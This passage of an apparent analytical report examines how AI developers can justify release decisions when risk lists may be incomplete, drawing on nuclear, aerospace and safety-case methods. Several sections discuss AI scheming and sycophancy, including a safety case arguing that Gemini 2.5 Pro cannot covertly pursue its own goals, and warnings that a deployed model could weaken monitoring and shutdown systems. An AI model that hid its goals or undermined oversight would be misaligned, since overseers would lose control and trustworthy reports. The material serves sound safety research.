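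A later paper, *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014), considers people who expect to be surprised. Its example has two medicines, each of which can succeed or fail. A third result, "none of the above", allows for unknown side effects and raises the number of possible situations from four to nine. The nine situations cover every possibility, but people can fully describe only the original four.

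Karni and Vierø then ask which bets on the unknown make sense, given that it must be possible to settle a bet. A ticket that pays $100 if either medicine turns out to have an unlisted effect can be settled. Someone who would pay up to $7 for it is behaving as if the chance were about 7%. But nobody can promise to deliver "the unlisted effect" if both medicines have only the listed effects, because there would be nothing to deliver. People can therefore give "other" a meaningful probability without being able to describe what it contains. The 7% is a fact about the buyer, though, and doesn't measure how many side effects there are.

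They also show that a discovery can leave people with more to discover. Mapping a new coast left less of the Earth unknown, but discovering the structure of DNA raised far more questions than it answered. Discovering risks from groups of AI agents looks more like the DNA case, because each new way for agents to affect each other suggests several more. People who add an entry to a list of AI risks, however, tend to assume that fewer risks remain to be found. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the theory to people who make decisions over a long period and expect their awareness to keep growing.

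### Completeness uncertainty

American nuclear engineers now have an official name for the problem. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, an NRC document about probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs), distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that come from limited knowledge:

| Kind | What the analyst is unsure about | Example for the clinic |
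|---|---|---|
| Parameter | The right value for a number in the model | How often the agent overlooks a medicine |
| Model | The right way to represent something | Whether two copies of the agent make independent mistakes |
| Completeness | What the model leaves out | Whether relatives use patients' accounts |

Completeness uncertainty covers both what analysts know they have left out and what they don't know about. They may knowingly leave something out because nobody has analysed it for that plant (earthquakes, for example), because they think its contribution to risk is negligible, or because nobody has a good method for analysing it, as with ageing equipment or the way an organisation runs.

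For known omissions, analysts can use a bounding analysis, which replaces a detailed estimate with a figure that is almost certainly too high. Suppose a developer's risk limit is 10 in 10,000 and the routes to harm it has listed add up to 8 in 10,000. If it can show that an omitted route adds at most 1 in 10,000, the total is at most 9 and the omission doesn't matter. If it can only show that the route adds at most 5, the total could exceed the limit, so it needs to study the route in detail.

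The method works only for things the analysts can name. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown omissions to other measures, such as safety margins, and the same guidance calls for monitoring, feedback and corrective action. Unlike Kaplan and Garrick, they therefore don't estimate a rate for the unknown part. Their examples of known omissions include effects that analysts left out because nobody had recognised they might exist, so the line between known and unknown omissions isn't perfectly clear.

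The distinction is useful for AI because many of the gaps people complain about are already known. OpenAI knew about persuasion when it stopped tracking that risk, and it knew about flattery before the GPT-4o update. A developer can't excuse gaps like these by saying that no list is ever complete. It could estimate an upper limit for each, or admit that it has no good way to do so.

### Is general-purpose AI different in kind?

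The nuclear guidance covers conventional reactors, but its foreword says the principles apply to other kinds of facility and other methods of assessing risk. People disagree about whether they apply to general-purpose AI.

Carpenter and colleagues think that AI differs in kind from drugs and climate change because nobody can list the harmful events that the most advanced AI might cause. If a new drug damages the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how harmful it is, so they mainly need to find out how often it happens. Climate scientists can likewise measure temperatures and sea levels. Carpenter and colleagues divide events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined, and they argue that probability loses much of its meaning when the last group may be large. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*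 (2025) similarly says that some possible harms from AI may be inconceivable and that nobody can quantify their probabilities.

The contrast with medicine is less convincing than it looks. Carpenter and colleagues themselves note that developing the standard terms, tests and reporting systems that make drug side effects countable took more than a century. Karni and Vierø list HIV among the discoveries that were unimaginable beforehand. Medicine's list of harms looks settled partly because people have had so long to discover unexpected ones. And if bets on "none of the above" make sense, an event can have a probability without a full description.

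Garrick takes the opposite view. In his 2018 lecture, he says that the main elements of a general method for quantifying any type of catastrophic risk already exist, and he lists "machine super intelligence" among the hazards to which it could usefully be applied. But he gives no worked example for AI, and he accepts that dangers from human activity are the most complex and change the fastest. Ziosi and colleagues take an intermediate position. They apply the ordinary vocabulary of risk management to AI but list unknown risks among the open problems.

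The most important difference may be physical. Nearly all of a reactor's worst accidents pass through the same event, the melting of the core. Lewis and colleagues observed that the whole probabilistic part of the 1975 study amounted to one fault tree with a core melt at the top. Engineers could monitor the temperature, add emergency cooling and put a strong building around the reactor, and these measures would help even against causes they had overlooked.

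The clinic's agent has a similar bottleneck. It can affect the world only by sending renewals, replying to patients and passing messages to staff, so the clinic can put a check on each. A general-purpose model with internet access has no such bottleneck. Flattering a lonely user, explaining how to grow a pathogen and breaking into another company's computers have almost nothing in common except that the model produced some output. Users also keep finding new uses for the model after its release, so the analysts' description of the system goes out of date even if the model doesn't change.

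Incompleteness is the same problem for an AI system with a fixed job and a few ways to affect the world as it was for reactor engineers, so their methods should carry over fairly well. With a general-purpose model that has no stated limits on its use, more risks fall outside the list, there is almost no relevant experience, and there is no equivalent of the reactor core to watch. Whether this is a difference in kind depends partly on definitions, but nobody can currently give a defensible number for what such a model's list leaves out.

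## How can a decision be justified when the list may be incomplete?

Developers must decide whether to release a model even when they can't show that their list of its risks is complete, but they can argue that the list is sufficient for that decision. Engineers in other industries support such claims by limiting how high the risk could be, adding a margin for what they missed, restricting where the system operates, or installing safeguards that work whatever the cause of a failure. Each of these arguments depends on something that AI developers often lack.

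### Is the whole range of risk on one side of the limit?

Analysts of nuclear waste repositories face an infinite number of possible futures and can study only a few. Tosoni, Salo and Zio found no consensus on what makes a set of scenarios comprehensive in *Scenario Analysis for the Safety Assessment of Nuclear Waste Repositories* (2018), and proposed a definition in *Scenario comprehensiveness in risk analysis* (2019). Analysts first estimate the lowest and highest values that the risk could have, given everything they are unsure about. Under this definition, the scenarios are comprehensive if both values are below the acceptable limit, which means the system is safe, or if both are above it, which means the system is unsafe. The scenarios are not comprehensive if the limit falls between the two values.

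Unlike the Lewis group's factor-of-two standard, this is close to sufficiency, because it depends on whether the remaining uncertainty could change the decision.

Tosoni and colleagues illustrated their method with a near-surface nuclear waste repository, but warned that this wasn't an actual safety assessment. (A longer account, Tosoni and Zio's *Comprehensiveness of scenarios in the safety assessment of nuclear waste repositories* (2019), places the case study in Belgium.) They drew a Bayesian network, a diagram of the factors that affect a system and how they influence each other. Each scenario was one combination of the factors' states. Where experts disagreed about a probability, the analysts allowed every weighted average of their answers, and where a probability came from computer simulations, they used a range. They then searched for the lowest and highest probability that the radiation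 dose to the public would exceed a safety threshold.

The first answer was between 0.03% and 99%. After further simulations, chosen to reduce the uncertainty as much as possible, it was between 3.3% and 86%. The example didn't include a limit, but if the limit were 10%, neither range would show whether the repository was safe. If it were 1%, the second range would show that the repository was unsafe. Even with the second range, the repository couldn't be called safe under any limit below 86%.

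The upper value is also reliable only if the network includes every important factor, because the method handles uncertain probabilities much better than missing factors. If the clinic with the messaging agent built such a network but left out the relatives who use patients' accounts, more simulations could produce a narrow range well below the clinic's limit, and that range could still be wrong.

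Justifying a decision also requires a limit on risk. Ziosi and colleagues give examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. AI companies mostly use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do rather than how likely it is to hurt anyone. A numerical limit isn't much use if nobody can explain where it came from. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a safety argument with a target of 1 in 10,000, and lists as an open doubt that nobody has derived the target or assessed how confident anyone should be of meeting it.

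### What can't present methods quantify?

The upper end of the range is hard to establish for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed quantitative models of cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The experts suggested that many current estimates may be lower bounds, because they cover only some of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can justify holding a model back but not releasing it. There are also no objective criteria for when a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, which has well-developed lists of attackers' methods.

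The estimates for the listed scenarios have problems too, because most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. Suppose an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at each. The whole attack succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but 50% of the time if the same skill determines success at all five. Modelling how the steps depend on each other is laborious, since five steps have 10 possible pairings and ten have 45, and there is little data on any of them.

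Checking the results is even harder. Insurers can compare a model of flood risk with flood records, but the AI catastrophes people are trying to predict haven't happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment could measure how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and analysts could compare the result with the figure in their risk model.

They also recommend building several risk models with different assumptions. Two models may give different estimates of the annual damage from cyberattacks but both predict that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That is enough to decide which safeguard to buy first, but not to approve a release, because all the models could have left out the same route to harm.

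### How large should a margin be?

If analysts can't estimate the unlisted risk directly, they can assume a ratio of unlisted to listed risk. Benjamin and colleagues found that early Space Shuttle flights were several times more dangerous than a careful analysis would have predicted. They propose a ratio based on how an organisation develops its system. The right-hand column below applies their ratios to a developer whose limit on total risk is 10 in 10,000. If the ratio is m, the listed risk can be at most 10 / (1 + m) in 10,000.

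| Circumstances | Unlisted risk ÷ listed risk | Highest acceptable listed risk (in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, and the risk has levelled off | 0 | 10 |
| New system, familiar technology, little time pressure, safety comes before cost | About 1 | 5 |
| New technology and significant time pressure, but safety comes first and managers listen to staff | About 2 | 3.3 |
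| As above, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety and management is hierarchical | About 4 | 2 |
| Extreme time pressure, technology well beyond what the organisation understands, and safety clearly comes second | Up to 9 | 1 |

A company that races its competitors to release a new kind of model probably belongs in one of the bottom two rows. It would need to show that its listed risks add up to no more than a fifth or a tenth of its limit. This requirement would sometimes stop an acceptable release. The first developer in the earlier example was right to release its model, since its listed risks were 8 and the true total was 8.5, but even a ratio of 1 would have prevented the release.

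Those ratios come mostly from rockets, and nobody has measured the equivalent for AI. The method also adds a smaller margin when the list is short, because the margin is a multiple of the risks the analysts included. The second developer, which had overlooked manipulation, had listed risks totaling 31 and set a limit of 50. With a ratio of 4, its estimate would rise to 155, and it would correctly hold the model back. If it had listed only self-improvement, with a risk of 1, the estimate would be 5, and the developer would release the same model. A margin can therefore help when a careful list misses a risk, but analysts still need to compile the list carefully.

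#### Adding unknown causes to the model

Everett and Dezfuli (2018), in *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, put unknown causes inside the fault tree. Next to the known causes of a failure, the analyst adds a branch called "unknown failure causes", joined by an OR gate. If the known and unknown causes are independent, the probability of the new branch is

P(unknown) = (P(total) − P(known)) / (1 − P(known))

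The known part comes from the fault tree and the total comes from experience with similar systems. For example, the clinic's tree gave a chance of about 20 in 10,000 that a renewal would conflict with another medicine and go out without a clinician's approval. Suppose audits at similar clinics found that this happens to 50 renewals in 10,000. The formula gives about 30 in 10,000 for causes that aren't in the tree, so the clinic should look for them before it spends more on the causes it knows about.

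This method lets analysts add a branch for each subsystem and see where the unknown causes are most likely to be, which a single margin for the whole system does not. A record of successful operation can also lower the estimate. But analysts have to judge what share of the risk their analysis found, which Everett and Dezfuli call its completeness. In their worked example, this share was 30% on average, but the figure was only illustrative.

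The method depends on having a reasonable belief about the total probability of failure. Rocket engineers have one, because failure rates have historically levelled off at around 1 in 200 launches, so a claim of less than 1 in 500 for a new rocket would be hard to believe. Everett and Dezfuli argue that this requirement is easy to meet, since someone with no belief about the total would have no grounds for suspecting that causes were missing. Their argument isn't convincing for AI, because a person can see that a list omits manipulation without having any idea how likely a new model is to cause a disaster.

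### Can developers restrict what the system is for?

A sufficient list is easier to make for a system that does less. Khlaaf takes her idea of an operating domain from automated driving, where a car may be safe on a motorway in clear weather but not in a city or in snow. For AI, she proposes that developers describe the application, the people involved, the ways people and data reach the system, the protected characteristics of the people it affects, and the assets at stake. Assessors have to consider every category, even where they don't expect a risk.

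This could have helped the clinic. Khlaaf lists the person who uses a system separately from the person whose data it holds. An analyst who had to fill in both might have asked whether they were always the same person, and so thought of the daughter who uses her mother's account.

Khlaaf would require a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model. She compares this with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard procedure for approving a "generic" vehicle. Her sample list has 17 areas of application, from law to conservation. Assessing them all would be a lot of work, but companies that build products on the model could do much of it.

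The larger problem is that people can use a model outside its intended domain. Documentation that says a model is for office work won't stop a criminal from using it for something else. Ziosi and colleagues argue that developers must consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. Responsibility can also become unclear when one company develops a model, another adapts it and a third puts it in a product. If each assumes that another checked for a danger, it may go unchecked.

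A restriction is strong evidence only if something enforces it. The clinic can enforce its domain by giving the agent only the tools it needs for its job. The developer of the underlying model can restrict who has access and which tools the model can use, but it loses most of this control if it publishes the weights. An operating domain can therefore make a product's list much shorter, but the developer still needs to list the dangers that the model poses in every product and those that arise when people misuse it.

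### Safeguards that work whatever the cause

Some safeguards can protect against failures that nobody predicted. In analyses that don't use probabilities, the NRC handles uncertainty with safety margins and defence in depth, which means several layers of protection so that no single failure leads to disaster. It doesn't always require engineers to identify every source of uncertainty.

A safety measure introduced after one accident can have the same effect. After foam destroyed *Columbia*, NASA began photographing the surface of each Shuttle in orbit so that astronauts could repair serious damage before returning. Benjamin and colleagues point out that this also protected against damage from micrometeoroids and space debris. Fixing only the foam problem would not have done so.

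Developers can release a model to a few people first, return to an earlier version, or shut the model down. A staged release limits how many people an unexpected problem can hurt, but it's a poor way to find rare problems. If a model seriously harms 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 10% chance of including a case. A trial with 30,000 users has a 95% chance, but someone still has to recognise the harm. OpenAI failed to do so in its trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

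Rolling back that update worked fairly well because OpenAI controlled the model and most of the harm built up over time. A rollback would not work for stolen weights, or for instructions that a terrorist had already copied. Other harms happen too fast for it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which sent more than four million orders to the market and lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes. It also describes the CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Sending that update to a few thousand computers first would probably have revealed the fault, so a staged release can help even when a rollback comes too late.

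The safeguards can also fail together. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a model already in use could weaken a company's safety systems, deliberately or because staff rely on it too much, and that a later model could exploit the weakness. A developer that counts monitoring, review and shutdown as three separate protections should check how many of them depend on the same AI model, because if they all do, one flaw could disable all three.

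With these safeguards, a developer needs to know less about what would cause a harm, but still needs to know how quickly the harm would develop, whether anyone would notice it, and whether anyone could reverse it. The safeguards therefore help most with gradual or reversible harms and least with sudden, permanent ones.

### What evidence should add a risk dimension?

Drouin and colleagues recommend monitoring, feedback and corrective action. To apply this, an AI developer should not only collect incident reports but also decide in advance which evidence would change its list, because after a surprise it will be under pressure to explain the surprise away or fit it under an existing heading.

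Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at their workshop that a risk model should be updated when the evidence changes, not only on scheduled dates. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack, a new test result, or the discovery that an important assumption is false. They recommend recording the evidence for each assumption and how confident the analysts are in it. The people maintaining the model can then see which parts new information has made out of date.

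The EU's code of practice already requires companies to search for further systemic risks, but a company could go further by publishing rules for what happens when it finds one. For example:

| Evidence | Required response |
|---|---|
| A serious incident fits no entry on the list | Add a provisional dimension within 30 days and review current releases |
| Two outside teams produce the same unlisted harm in experiments | Begin work on a test, even if no incident has occurred |
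| A serious incident follows a good score on the relevant test | Stop relying on that test until someone has explained the result |
| A new model has much greater abilities, or users connect it to a new kind of tool | Repeat the hazard analysis before wider release |
| Someone proposes removing a dimension | Publish the reason and the evidence that would restore it |

The second row matters because waiting for an incident is unacceptable if the first one could kill thousands of people. Vaid's experiments on cheating among AI agents, for instance, could justify a new test before anyone had seen the same behaviour in a company. Someone outside the company should decide whether an incident fits an existing entry.

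Such rules would also show how long an approval should last. Google DeepMind published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals, partly because the model lacked certain abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues object that some of these abilities make a model more useful, so the company will work to improve them. They recommend that the argument specify what behaviour would invalidate it. Otherwise, staff could keep relying on the argument after the facts had changed.

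### How a safety case makes the claim

A safety case puts all of this in one place. It begins with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and gives an argument and evidence for each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine one with this structure:

- **Main claim:** Deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk.
  - **First part:** It would not give attackers significant extra help with conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards.
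  - **Second part:** It poses no risk of novel cyberattacks.

The second part covers everything the first leaves out, so it resembles Kaplan and Garrick's residual category and is just as hard to test. The second part is still necessary because a developer that considered only conventional attacks couldn't conclude anything about cyber risk as a whole.

The clinic could make the claim about its list explicit in the same way:

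- **Main claim:** The agent is safe enough to answer messages at this clinic for the next six months.
  - **Identification:** The five listed hazards include every hazard large enough to change this decision.
  - **Control:** The risk from each listed hazard is within its limit.
  - **Containment:** If another hazard appears, staff will notice and stop the agent before it causes serious harm.

The clinic might support the identification claim with two hazard lists written by separate teams, a comparison with recorded incidents, and interviews with its receptionists. The containment claim gives the clinic some protection if the identification claim is wrong. But the clinic shouldn't treat the two claims as independent, because staff who never considered that relatives might use patients' accounts are also unlikely to notice when such use causes harm.

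### How reviewers attack it

Specialists call a specific reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. "The list may be incomplete" is too vague to be a useful one, because it is always true and nobody can resolve it. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for each doubt, the assumptions behind it, and how much damage it could do to the argument. For the clinic, a reviewer might write:

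| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Doubt | The hazard list omits advice based on the wrong person's record |
| Reason | A receptionist says that many patients share accounts with their children |
| Assumption | The people sharing accounts also ask about their own health |
| Severity | High, because it undermines both the identification claim and the tests, all of which used messages from patients |

The clinic can now read a few hundred messages to find out whether the doubt is justified. If it dismisses the doubt, it should keep the card and add its reasons so that a later reviewer can check them.

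For example, six reviewers spent about one day a week for three months reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. The company had argued that a model could cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals only if it could hide its actions as well as a highly skilled human and had a basic understanding of its own situation. The company then presented tests suggesting that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities.

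The reviewers made their own list of ways the model could cause severe harm before judging the company's argument. They noted that the company's framework divides risk into misuse, AI research and misalignment, which leaves out combinations, such as a criminal using a model that also has goals of its own. The framework also didn't cover mistakes or interactions between AI systems, which Google DeepMind's researchers had discussed elsewhere. It was also unclear where the safety case applied, because the company's term "internal deployment" could mean one research team or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search.

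The reviewers used the Knight Capital and CrowdStrike accidents as counter-examples to the claim about hiding. In both cases, a single bad change got past ordinary checks although nobody was hiding anything. This is a good objection, but only one of the accidents meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. Knight Capital's loss was too small, while CrowdStrike's outage caused estimated losses of at least $2 billion in Britain alone. One case can refute a claim that something can't happen, but it doesn't show how often it would.

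The reviewers praised the company for publishing an unusually clear argument, but they couldn't tell whether the company had used the safety case to approve the model or only as research. They judged the safety case by the standard for approving a model, which may be stricter than its purpose required. Doubts about the list of dangers would matter for either use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) similarly finds that safety cases for advanced AI in general depart from many of the methods established industries rely on, which makes them less effective.

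### How confident can anyone be?

A safety case can include a probability and still be wrong. Suppose a developer argues that its model has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, and reviewers are 95% confident in the argument. If the argument is wrong, they think the chance could be 1 in 100. The overall chance is then up to

0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0006

or about 6 in 10,000. Most of it comes from the possibility that the argument has a flaw, such as a missing route to harm, so reducing the 1 in 10,000 further would hardly help.

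Reaching even 95% confidence is difficult. Barrett, Fox and colleagues studied a small part of the cyber safety case, with seven components that all had to be right. If errors in the components are independent, each component needs about 99.3% confidence for overall confidence to reach 95%, because 0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95. With only 95% confidence in each, overall confidence would fall to about 70%. A full safety case has many more components, and few people could honestly claim 99.3% confidence in "the system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks".

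Confidence in a claim increases if separate arguments support it. Two independent arguments that each have an 80% chance of being sound give a 96% chance that at least one is sound. But two arguments based on the same list of risks are not independent, because both will fail if the list has a serious gap.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues conclude that it is an open question whether there is a practical way to reach the confidence required for the most serious harms. They still recommend trying to assess confidence, because the attempt improves the safety case, and they want people from outside the company to look for flaws in the case. The 2026 reviewers of Google DeepMind's case didn't estimate their confidence, because they thought an estimate would have little value until the company had dealt with the outstanding doubts. *Defeater Cards* warns that people can manipulate numerical confidence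 estimates to create an illusion of rigour.

Some researchers use language models to estimate probabilities when human experts are scarce. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried this and thought it deserved further study, partly because other people can repeat the process. Jackson and colleagues warn that it could be circular, because the models that estimate the risk share their design with the models under assessment. Repeating the process would reproduce any blind spot that both sets of models share.

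A developer can also gain confidence by making a narrower claim. For example, it may be able to show that 1,000 vetted users, with no access to hacking tools, are unlikely to cause more than a stated amount of damage in three months, even if it would struggle to show that the model poses no cyber risk to anyone. If it can't make a convincing case even for the narrower claim, it has no good argument for a wider release.
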